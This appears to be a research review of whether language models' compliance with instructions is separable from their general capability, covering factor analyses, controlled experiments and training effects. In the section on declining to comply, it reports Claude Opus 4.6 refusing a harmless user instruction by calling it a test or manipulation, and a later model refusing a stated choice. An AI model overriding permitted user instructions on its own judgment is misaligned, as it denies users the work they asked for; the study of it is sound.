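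However, the models were trained on IFEval, the test that measured their compliance. According to Jin and colleagues' blog post about the study, the training data had roughly 500 examples, and IFEval has only 541 prompts. The models may have learned its 25 types of constraint, or even particular prompts, without becoming more compliant in general. The experiment didn't include a second compliance test, which would have shown whether their compliance had improved more generally.

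After the fine-tuning, mathematics scores rose by five and three points in the two Qwen models and did not improve in the other two. The causal graph predicts much larger gains. In the graph for Llama-3-8B, each point of the instruction-following factor adds 0.27 points in mathematics, so the fine-tuning should have added about nine points. The weights for the Qwen models imply gains of about 11 points each. The experiment therefore supports a modest effect in some models.

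Jin and colleagues think mathematics scores may improve because the test requires answers in the correct format. If so, part of a mathematics score measures compliance, and the model didn't become better at mathematics.

They also estimated the average effect of fine-tuning from the leaderboard scores, adjusting for pre-training compute. The effect was about +14 points for IFEval, +4 for mathematics and −4 for MMLU-Pro, with smaller changes on the other tests. These estimates are observational, since developers choose which models to fine-tune and for what purpose. The researchers warn that the estimates could be biased if, for example, people who want a good mathematics model tend to start from Qwen.

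### When the label is the only evidence

Maimon and colleagues derived eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and named one of them "Instruction following & generation". To choose the name, they gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 short summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings on that factor and had them propose a label.

One of the main tasks on this factor is the version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers. Maimon and colleagues say its main difficulty is avoiding made-up claims. It doesn't check whether an answer meets stated requirements. SQuALITY, a summarisation test, is also weak support for the label, because it loads at 0.78 on a different factor, "Precision & fidelity".

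In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, TruthfulQA had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. The two studies may have used different versions of the test, but factor names can still mislead. The same benchmark can load highly on a factor called "reasoning" in one study and "instruction following" in another, depending on which other tests are included and who names the factor.

When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, all eight of their factors reappeared with little change. This shows that the pattern of scores is reliable, but not that the factors are named correctly.

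Their study was also unlikely to detect compliance, for reasons unrelated to the label. All 60 models were instruction-tuned, and the researchers wrote three prompts per task that produced valid answers from every kind of model. This is sensible for comparing abilities, but it removes many of the failures that would reveal a difference in compliance.

### Why the results differ

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Dimensions | Compliance test |
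|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 3 | None |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 1 | IFBench |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Up to 39 | Principal components | 1, and a borderline second | None among the main weights |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | 15 families | 12 | Sloth | 3 | IFEval |
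| Jin and colleagues | Over 1,500 | 6 | Causal factor model | 3 | IFEval |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | 8 | None behind the label |

The results for the two compliance tests seem to conflict. IFBench fits the general factor well, while IFEval falls on a separate dimension. The tests differ, but the choice of models could explain most of the disagreement.

Jin and colleagues compared models with the same base, which differ fairly little in general ability. In their four groups, the correlation between general ability and the instruction-following factor works out to between 0.37 and 0.62. In a sample ranging from small models to the best ones, the standard deviation of general ability might be 15 instead of about 6. If everything else in their equations stayed the same, the correlation would then be between 0.70 and 0.87. The top of that range is about the same as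 IFBench's loading of 0.86.

So the range of models could explain both results. This is only an illustration, since the link between the first two factors changed when the researchers changed the sample. But it means that someone choosing between models of similar strength has more reason to care about compliance than the single factor in the 156-model study suggests.

None of these analyses includes two compliance tests from different developers. Hardy and colleagues treated IFEval's prompts as separate tests, but those prompts all came from one benchmark. The studies therefore support imperfect correlation, the weakest of the four claims, but do not test whether a general compliance factor exists.

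The 156-model data come closest to allowing a test for a separate compliance factor. They include IFBench, which has a loading of 0.86 on the general factor, and τ-bench, which has a loading of 0.82. In τ-bench, a model acts as a customer-service agent and has to follow a company's rules. If the two benchmarks shared only the general factor, their scores should correlate at about 0.70 (0.86 × 0.82). If each also had a loading of 0.4 on a compliance factor, the correlation would be about 0.86. With 156 models, chance would typically change the correlation by only about 0.04, so the difference would be easy to see.

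However, parallel analysis would miss a factor of that size on just two of ten tests, because the second eigenvalue would be below 0.5, and random data produce second eigenvalues above 1.

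## Experiments that hold ability fixed

Researchers can also look for non-compliance in a single model. They find questions that the model answers correctly, change only the instruction, and count how often it still gives its usual answer. The model has already answered these questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. It could still lack a skill that the new instruction requires, or fail to understand the instruction.

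### Familiar tasks with a different goal

Farajidizaji and Raina used nine datasets, including the RACE-Middle reading test. They tested five models from the open Qwen3.5 family, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. The models share a design and a training recipe, so size should account for most of the differences between them.

Three of the datasets contain multiple-choice questions, and the altered instruction was to choose a wrong option. Another three contain short texts, such as snippets of film reviews, to classify as positive or negative, and the altered instruction was to give the opposite label. The rest contain arithmetic word problems, and the altered instruction was to give twice the correct answer.

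As a formula, their instruction-following failure rate (IFFR) is:

IFFR = (questions answered correctly under both instructions) / (questions answered correctly under the normal instruction)

Under the altered instruction, giving the normally correct answer is a failure to comply. Random guessing would give an IFFR of about 25% on four-option questions and 50% on sentiment.

| Dataset | Altered instruction | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
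|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | Choose a wrong option | 96% | 98% | 81% | 25% | 4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Choose a wrong option | 80% | 92% | 36% | 20% | 1% |
| Multi-class Sentiment | Give the opposite label | 96% | 90% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| FinancialPhraseBank | Give the opposite label | 98% | 94% | 33% | 57% | 2% |
| MAWPS | Double the answer | 61% | 24% | 25% | 4% | 6% |
| MultiArith | Double the answer | 61% | 22% | 20% | 5% | 18% |

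The results on Multi-class Sentiment are more informative than those on RACE-Middle, because larger models were hardly better at classifying sentiment. Accuracy under the normal instruction rose only from 88% to 90% with model size, while the failure rate fell from 96% to 3%. Better sentiment recognition can't explain that drop, but the larger models may have been better at understanding instructions, which is also a form of capability.

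MultiArith is an exception to the trend. The 27B model solved more of the problems than the 9B model (97% versus 78%), but it also had a higher rate of compliance failures (18% versus 5%). This is weak evidence that compliance can get worse as ability improves, because the dataset has only 180 problems and the 27B model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the three wordings of the instruction. On the other two arithmetic datasets, the 27B model failed to comply no more than 6% of the time.

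Another weakness of the arithmetic rates is that IFFR counts a failure only when the model returns the original answer, so a model that tries to double the answer and gets it wrong doesn't count as failing. Small models make many arithmetic mistakes, which may be why the 2B model seems so much more compliant on MAWPS than on RACE-Middle.

### Similar scores with different causes

A simpler measure would be the share of all questions on which the model gives the original answer despite the altered instruction. On MultiArith this share was almost the same for the smallest and largest models, 14.81% and 17.22%. Multiplying the published percentages by 180 gives approximate counts:

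| Problems, averaged over three wordings | 0.8B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved under the normal instruction | 16 | 175 |
| Original answer given when told to double it | 27 | 31 |
| Both | 10 | 31 |
| IFFR | 61% | 18% |

The simpler measure makes the two models look about equally compliant because the small model could solve very few of the problems, so it rarely had a correct answer to give instead of complying. On the problems it could solve, the small model usually ignored the instruction, while the large model usually followed it.

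The small model also gave the original answer to about 17 problems that it had got wrong under the normal instruction, so one attempt with one prompt is an imperfect check of what a model can solve. The small model's IFFR of 61% is also very uncertain because it depends on only 16 problems.

The simpler measure can also count a compliant answer as a failure. Suppose a model mistakes a positive comment for a negative one. If it then follows the instruction to give the opposite label, it writes "positive", which matches the original label. On Multi-class Sentiment, the 27B model gave the original label 10% of the time, but its IFFR was only 3%.

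### Do the small models understand the request?

Some of the results count against the objection that small models do not understand the altered instruction, although the fall in IFFR with size fits it. On all three multiple-choice datasets, the 2B model was more accurate than the 0.8B model but more often failed to comply. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9B model classified 94% of the sentences correctly, but its failure rate averaged 57% over the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. These figures imply that it failed less than 10% of the time with one wording and more than 60% of the time with each of the others. All three wordings were plain-English versions of the same instruction. The model was clearly able to give the opposite label, but whether it did so depended on the phrasing.

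A sceptic could reply that a model that understands only one phrasing has a limited understanding of the request, but that is harder to argue for large models. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested instructions that go against what models learn in training, including requests for deliberately wrong answers. It doesn't first check that the model knows the right answer, but not knowing it would make the request easier to satisfy.

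| Model | Followed requests for incorrect answers (English) |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 90% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% |

Qwen3 235B has almost 300 times as many parameters as the smallest model in Farajidizaji and Raina's study, yet it still mostly failed when it had to answer without reasoning first. A model that large can very likely tell what an incorrect answer is. A score of exactly 0% also looks more like a fixed response pattern than repeated misunderstandings.

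Models sometimes state the right course of action and then fail to carry it out. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), models received two conflicting tasks and had to do the one with higher priority. Among answers that fitted neither task, the most common error in eight of nine models was choosing the right task but doing it incorrectly. Those models understood what to do, but some may have lacked the skill.

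An experiment can avoid this ambiguity by checking the task and the instructions in the same attempt. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests AI agents, including current models such as GPT-6 Astra, adds rules of behaviour to tasks that a reference model could already solve. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent passed every check on the outcome and the final reply but broke an instruction, such as one about when to ask for clarification. Annotators built some of the tasks by adding instructions until the reference model failed, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, the problem is not limited to small or old models.

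### Changing an answer the model knows

In KCIF, the test in which models alter their answers to multiple-choice questions, Murthy and colleagues first had each model give only the letter of the correct option. They used its score on this task as a baseline for its scores under other instructions, such as printing the answer in capitals, adding one to it if it is a number, or sorting the incorrect options.

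| Model | Baseline score | Average drop, in points | Share of baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 33 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 31 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75% | 39 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 30 | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 40 | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 41 | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 34 | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 29 | 36.2% |

Within each family, larger models lose a steadily smaller share of their baseline, but the drop in points barely changes. The smallest Qwen model started at 36%, so it could lose at most 36 points, and it lost nearly all of them. The share lost is the better comparison with IFFR because it estimates how much of the model's knowledge disappears when the instruction changes.

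Following most of these instructions takes extra skills, so the drops in score overstate non-compliance. Two parts of the study come closer to measuring compliance alone. In one, models had to give the text of the correct option instead of its letter, which only requires copying. Qwen2.5 14B lost 20 points on this task, while the 32B and 72B versions lost one and four.

The other part used instructions that didn't apply. If the answer to a question is "Paris", an instruction to add one to any numeric answer should change nothing. Scores were still 5–20% lower at every model size than when the models simply printed the answer. Poor arithmetic can't explain the drop, because the correct response was to leave the answer unchanged. The models may have applied the instruction where it didn't belong, which would be too much compliance rather than too little.

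In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) made an even smaller change, to the labels on the answer options. They asked 20 instruction-tuned models the same questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and told them to reply with only the label. Average accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 42% with letters, 63% with numbers and 33% with Roman numerals.

Larger models had this problem too. When the labels changed from numbers to Roman numerals, the score of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fell from 45% to 40%, while that of a model with 70 billion fell from 81% to 8%. Lim and Lim accepted only exact matches, so a reply with the right label and one extra word would fail. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the larger model's score with Roman numerals by 35 points, which suggests that it already had much of the ability. Lim and Lim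 had compressed the models to save memory and tested the largest ones on only about 700 MMLU questions, so the exact figures may not hold for the full versions.

These results also show a weakness in the whole design, because a baseline score already depends on compliance. That 70-billion-parameter model would seem to know 47% of the answers with letters as labels and 81% with numbers. If researchers used the letter labels to select the questions it "can solve", they would leave out many that it knows.

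### Instructions against examples

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) uses instructions that almost any model can follow, then adds pressure to break them. In one condition, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The conversation continues with a series of questions, each followed by a prewritten "EU" reply presented as the model's own. The model then writes its own reply to a new question.

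The researchers tested 13 models with between 1 and 50 of these contrary turns. In five "fixed-output" conditions, the model had to repeat a word or sentence whatever the question was. In eight "task-based" conditions, it had to do something with the question, such as translate it into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. They measured compliance as the share of final replies that followed the original instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

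| Model | Fixed-output conditions | Task-based conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Compliance ranged from 1% to 99% in the fixed-output conditions and from 4% to 70% in the task-based ones. The design also helps answer the objection about understanding. After a single contrary turn, 12 of the 13 models still followed the task-based instructions more than half the time, so they must have understood them. Most of those models fell to half or below as the contrary turns accumulated. The fixed-output results are less clear evidence of understanding, because four models, including GPT-5.2, were already at or below 50% after one turn.

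A follow-up with three models suggests why the fixed-output conditions are harder. Models did about as badly when they had to classify each question with one word as when they had to repeat a fixed word. When they had to write a few sentences on a fixed topic, they did at least as well on average as in the task-based conditions. Identical short replies seem especially easy to copy, so fixed-output compliance may mostly measure resistance to copying, which is much narrower than following instructions.

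Compliance also depended on the content of the instruction, which a single compliance score would hide. On average, the models complied 32% of the time when told to write "I love being helpful" and 18% of the time when told to write "I hate being helpful". Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time with instructions that agreed with its trained values or with the facts, and 6% of the time with instructions that went against them.

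A model that follows the pattern may also be interpreting the conversation reasonably, since the user has seen up to 50 replies of the wrong kind and never objected. In one case, Hermes-4 reasoned that the user had asked for Russian by mistake and wanted French. Camassa and Shiller told six models in advance that someone else had written the earlier replies. Five then complied more, with Gemma 3 12B rising from 14% to 54%, so misreading the situation explains some of the failures. Llama 3.3, which had complied every time, fell to 52%. The researchers think this was probably noise, but noise seems unlikely to account for such a large drop with 15 trials at each conversation length.

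Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, found that adding one sentence can undo the effect of an instruction. They told a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat one word as if it were another, such as "mouse" as "letter", and then gave it a sentence to complete. The instruction alone changed which word the model preferred, but adding a sentence that used the words the opposite way reversed the preference again. The same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction, so the model wasn't simply copying it. The added sentence seems to have changed how the model interpreted the instruction, though they tested only one model.

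### What 13 models can show about a correlation

Camassa and Shiller compared each model's compliance with its scores on IFBench and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In the task-based conditions, compliance correlated at 0.55 with IFBench (p = 0.052) and 0.35 with GPQA (p = 0.24). In the fixed-output conditions, neither correlation was significant (both p > 0.28). They conclude that robustness in the fixed-output conditions is "a distinct property unrelated to general intelligence".

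The data can't support a conclusion that strong. To find the range of true correlations that fit an observed correlation r, statisticians first transform it:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n independent models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.316 for 13 models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and then reversing the transformation gives a 95% confidence interval.

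| Observed correlation, 13 models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 0.35 | −0.25 to 0.76 |
| 0.55 | 0.00 to 0.84 |

With only 13 models, even an observed correlation of zero would be consistent with a true correlation of 0.5, and a study would find a significant result for a true correlation of that size only about 40% of the time. The intervals for GPQA and IFBench also overlap too much to tell which benchmark predicts compliance better. According to the simulations in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (2013), stable estimates typically need a sample of close to 250.

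The 13 models aren't fully independent, since they include two each from the Llama, Claude, Gemma and Qwen families. In the fixed-output conditions, the two Llama models are so far ahead of the others that their benchmark scores could largely determine the correlation.

One result that Camassa and Shiller don't emphasise gives more support to the idea of a compliance trait. Models that resisted contrary examples in the fixed-output conditions also tended to resist them in the task-based conditions. Across the 13 models, average compliance in the two correlates at 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.90. But both use the same conversation format, so the correlation may reflect a narrow resistance to contrary examples rather than a general tendency to comply.

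The differences between individual models are better established than the correlations. In the fixed-output conditions, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B complied 1% of the time, over 2,100 trials each. Neither chance nor model size can explain this difference.

### Reasoning and stages of training

GPT-5.2 and Hermes-4 70B complied much more often when they could reason before answering. In the fixed-output conditions, compliance rose from 17% to 64% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4. In Camassa and Shiller's main results, the figure for GPT-5.2 without reasoning is 10% instead of 17%, but the increase is large either way. In the task-based conditions, compliance rose from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4.

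Reasoning also tends to improve performance on hard questions, so this result doesn't separate compliance from capability. It does suggest that much of the original failure was not due to a fixed limit on what the models could do. In one reply, Hermes-4 identified the conflict, concluded that it should answer "USA", and then wrote "EU". This is about as clear an example as a behavioural test can provide of a model failing to follow an instruction it was able to follow, but it is only one reply.

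The researchers also tested three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model released at several stages of post-training. The first version had only supervised fine-tuning. The second added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The third added reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

| Stage of training | Fixed-output conditions | Task-based conditions |
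|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | 4% |
| With DPO | 11% | 22% |
| With DPO and reinforcement learning | 11% | 22% |

The improvement was larger than the averages suggest when there was little pressure. After one contrary turn, DPO raised compliance from 43% to 85% in the fixed-output conditions and from 30% to 94% in the task-based ones. Reinforcement learning did not raise compliance further. If it improved the model's mathematics or programming, then capability rose without compliance. Camassa and Shiller didn't measure capability at each stage, so the comparison shows that training changes compliance but not whether it does so independently of capability.

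### Declining to comply

Some models may fail to comply because they object to the instruction. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a simple choice modelled on the marshmallow test for children. In one version, the model could take one marshmallow immediately or wait for two, and the user told it to take one. In another, taking early would earn up to 15 marshmallows and waiting only three, and the user told it to wait. The better option was obvious in both cases, so the experiment holds ability roughly fixed.

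Average compliance over the two versions ranged from 2.5% to 100%, and differed widely between models of similar size and capability. Seven models mostly complied in both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did. In 11 of the 20 trials in which the user told it to wait, it called the instruction a test or an attempt at manipulation. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, waited every time it was told to, but still refused to take the smaller reward.

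Opus 4.6 understood the instruction and gave a reason for ignoring it, which is a different kind of non-compliance from a small model choosing the right option out of habit. Both would score low on a test that counts only final actions. Low scores can also come from confusion. For example, Qwen3 30B often took a marshmallow in the last round because it thought the session was over. The study used one scenario with 20 trials per version, so it can't show whether a model that resists here would also resist instructions about format or length.

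### When constraints interfere with the task

The experiments so far measure whether a model follows an instruction about a task it can do. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether adding an instruction makes the model worse at the task.

They first collected mathematics, programming and question-answering problems that a model had solved. From each successful answer they derived five constraints that the answer already met, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure. For example, if the model had solved an equation by substitution, one constraint might be to use substitution. They then gave the model the same problem with the constraints added. SustainScore is the share of these problems that the model still solves, whether or not it meets the constraints.

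The score would be 100% if constraints had no effect and the model always gave the same answer. Among 21 models, it ranged from 64.1% for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 91.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores were lowest in programming. GPT-4.1 mini followed 90.9% of the instructions in IFEval, but with constraints added, it solved only 50.8% of the programming problems it had solved without them.

Models often met the constraints but did worse on the task as a result, which a score for compliance alone would not show. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 1 to 16 required keywords, they met over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

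The interference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a model will fail some of the problems it once solved if it tries them again or if they are reworded. To check this, Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions without adding constraints. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of these, compared with 89.4% of the problems with constraints. Rewording therefore accounts for about half of the total drop, although Qi and colleagues call its effect negligible. The constraints themselves lowered mathematics scores by about five percentage points. There is no such control for programming or question answering.

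Qi and colleagues call the constraints "self-evident", which is also misleading in some cases. An answer can meet a 143-word requirement by accident, but meeting it on purpose takes careful counting. When they added one constraint at a time, length constraints reduced the score most, to an average of 77.2% over the three subjects, and structure constraints reduced it least, to 85.0%. Even the smaller drop may include the effect of rewording.

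The researchers manually checked 50 failures and found two main types. In some, the reasoning went wrong, and in others the model found the right solution but left out a unit or used the wrong format. Models trained to reason step by step were more prone to format errors. In the failures where the solution was right, the added constraints caused the model to break a different requirement, so SustainScore partly measures compliance, not only problem-solving ability.

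More capable models lost less. Across the 21 models, SustainScore correlates at 0.74 with accuracy on the original problems and at 0.55 with IFEval scores. These figures are rough, partly because five of the models have the same programming accuracy, 77.1%, which may be an error. How well a model keeps solving problems under constraints therefore seems to depend at least as much on its skill at the problems as on how well it follows instructions. But models with similar accuracy and IFEval scores can still differ in SustainScore. GPT-4.1 mini scores 76.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 87.4%, though they are within two points of each other on both of the other measures.

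Qi and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the next word. Seven models gave more weight to the constraints in failed answers than in successful ones, especially towards the end. This fits the idea that constraints draw processing away from the problem. But the models may instead have given the constraints more weight because they were already failing, and the researchers did not change the attention to find out which comes first.

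## How compliance changes with model size and training

Comparisons of released models can show whether compliance and capability rise together, but they rarely show why, because developers change many things between models. Experiments that change only a model's size or one stage of its training are more informative. As capability rises in these experiments, compliance sometimes rises and sometimes falls, depending largely on what the training rewards.

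### Size

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Human labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested models on removing offensive words from a sentence. Model size had a large effect on how well they did this, while tuning had almost none.

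| Success at removing the words | 0.35B | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

The labellers judged answers to ordinary requests, such as writing a short story or listing ideas. An untuned model may not answer at all, so even a weak attempt by a tuned model is an improvement. Removing certain words while leaving the rest of a sentence intact takes precise editing, which the smaller models probably couldn't do even when they attempted the task.

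Some early results suggested that compliance could worsen with model size, a pattern called inverse scaling. In OpenAI's 2021 study of Codex, for example, buggy examples in the prompt hurt performance more in larger models. Newer evidence mostly suggests the opposite. In Farajidizaji and Raina's reading test, for instance, larger models mostly complied more.

Compliance doesn't always improve smoothly with model size. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested the Qwen3 family on IFEval. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on MathIF, a set of mathematics problems with added constraints.

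| Qwen3 model | IFEval prompts passed, without reasoning | MathIF problems solved, without constraints | MathIF prompts with every constraint met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| 4B | 73% | 68% | 44% |
| 8B | 75% | 70% | 38% |
| 14B | 77% | 71% | 51% |
| 32B | 76% | 73% | 44% |

Mathematical ability rises at every step, while compliance on MathIF falls twice. With 420 prompts, either fall could be due to chance. Still, the 32B model is eight times the size of the 4B model and no more compliant on this test.

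In a test of business chatbots, smaller versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 broke more rules than the full models but were almost as accurate. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 models and settings on 600 customer queries, along with reference passages and detailed rules about tone, format and scope. GPT-5 broke the rules 660 times and answered 88% of the queries correctly, while GPT-5-nano, its smallest version, broke them 848 times and answered 87% correctly. The gap in violations was larger between GPT-4.1 (782) and GPT-4.1-mini (1,077), and their accuracy was also within a percentage point. The smaller models may have stayed accurate because the passages supplied much of the knowledge they needed.

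Tripathi and colleagues work for Yellow.ai, which sells such systems, and their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested. Across their 13 entries, more accurate models generally broke fewer rules (the correlation between accuracy and number of violations is −0.72), although a smaller version of the same model could lose compliance and keep its accuracy. These figures don't support their statement that compliance and accuracy had seemed largely independent until they tested GPT-5.

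### Instruction tuning

To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like an answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

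Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. Preference doesn't measure compliance alone, since people also like truthful or well-written answers, but the labellers also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably.

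The training made the model worse at some other tasks, including two reading-comprehension tests and translation from French, an effect called an "alignment tax". Mixing in updates that kept the model good at predicting its original training text greatly reduced this loss, and labellers liked the resulting model just as much. The loss of capability therefore came from the training method and was not necessary for compliance.

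Later work, including Sloth and Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, also found that tuning can raise IFEval scores much more than most others.

### Does tuning create compliance or bring it out?

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on 1,030 responses without their instructions. If tuning teaches a model which response belongs to which instruction, this training should fail. A judge model compared the models' answers with those of a normally tuned model, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

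| Training of Llama-2-7B | Win rate against normal instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Responses without instructions | 43% |
| Mathematics word problems only | 24% |
| Poems only | 23% |
| Chess games only | 2% |

The model trained on responses alone did nearly as well as the normally tuned one. Models trained on a single task also got better at following instructions, except the one trained on chess. A model trained only to write poems from their titles usually answered a request for a recipe with a recipe.

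The base model already seems able to distinguish responses that fit an instruction from those that don't. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability of an instruction's real response with that of a response to a different instruction. The real response was more probable 80% of the time under the base model and 77% of the time under the tuned model. The base model normally produces other text instead, such as further questions, because it assigns that text a higher probability.

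They also wrote three simple rules that adjust the base model's word probabilities without further training. The rules steadily raise the chance of ending the reply, penalise words already used, and change the probability of 15 words and symbols, such as "I" and "should". With these rules, the base model won 24% of comparisons. None of the rules refers to what the instruction asks, so the link between request and answer must have come from pre-training.

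Llama-2's pre-training data may have included examples of instructions with answers, but the results were similar for OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include any. In a blog post also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt concludes that it is "pretty hard to get language models to not follow general instructions".

These experiments concern a basic kind of compliance, treating a request as something to answer. Meeting exact constraints is a further step. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra information a model needs to reach a given IFEval score. They looked for the shortest program that would achieve the score, and its length included any prompt, training data or changed parameters.

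The pre-trained Olmo3 7B could reach a score of 68.5%, but only with a program of about three megabytes. After post-training, a program of roughly a kilobyte was enough to get close to the model's best score. Post-training thus greatly shortened the program needed for a good score, which was already possible after pre-training. Practice may explain part of this change, because the post-training data included examples for this kind of test.

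The same thing happened with school mathematics. The pre-trained model could reach 67.6% but needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes to do so, while after post-training it needed hardly any program. Tuning therefore brings out mathematical ability much as it brings out compliance, so revealing compliance that was already within reach is not evidence that compliance is a separate trait.

Even before reinforcement learning, models can also comply with more prompts if given more attempts. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models on IFEval with one attempt per prompt and with 64. The share of prompts with at least one successful attempt was over 20% higher with 64. Some of that gain is luck, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. But reinforcement learning needs these occasional successes, because it can only reward compliant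 answers that the model produces.

### Training for reasoning

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and reward only the right answer. Fu and colleagues built MathIF to find out how this affects compliance. They took 360 problems from four collections, ranging from primary school to olympiad level, and 60 from the American AIME competition. Each prompt adds one, two or three constraints, such as avoiding commas, answering in Chinese or ending with an exact phrase, and a program checks whether the response meets them. The 23 reasoning models tested met all the constraints on 8% to 51% of prompts.

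They then trained four Qwen2.5 models using about 18,000 worked solutions, reinforcement learning, or both. The general-purpose 7B model gave the clearest results.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | MathIF prompts with every constraint met | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
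| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Mathematical ability rose by up to 19 points while compliance fell by half. The other three models initially met all the constraints on at most 10% of prompts, so their compliance could not fall much. Their largest fall was about two points, or nine prompts, which could be due to chance.

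The last row of the table suggests that the fall in compliance is partly avoidable. The format reward gave the model a tenth of a point for marking off its reasoning from its answer. It didn't reward the model for meeting the constraints in MathIF, yet it prevented most of the fall. It also reduced the gain in mathematics.

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer, so the model loses track of the instruction. In their data, compliance was lower when reasoning was longer, but this is weak evidence because harder problems also produce longer reasoning. Their experiments are more convincing. When they made a small model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, it met fewer constraints. When they limited reasoning to about 1,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, the same model met all the constraints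 on 19% of prompts and averaged 29% in mathematics. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, these figures were 14% and 40%.

Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 44% to 59%, so the model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had been breaking. But the share of problems it solved fell from 70% to 64%, and it fell by more for the two smaller models tested.

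Some of their other evidence for a trade-off is weaker. They infer that models sacrifice one goal for the other because, in four models, few replies both solved the problem and met all the constraints. But two independent low success rates would produce the same pattern. The DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B solved 36% of the problems and met all the constraints on 22% of prompts. If these results were independent, it would do both on 8% of prompts, solve only the problem on 28% and meet only the constraints on 14%.

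Across the 23 released models in the study, compliance correlates with mathematical ability at 0.77, which does not support the claim that better reasoners obey less. The trade-off appears when a particular model receives more training in mathematics alone. Developers usually train the models they release for both, though not always equally. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and a DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen 7B both solve 65% of the problems when there are no constraints. When there are constraints, the first meets all of them on 15% of prompts and the second on 26%.

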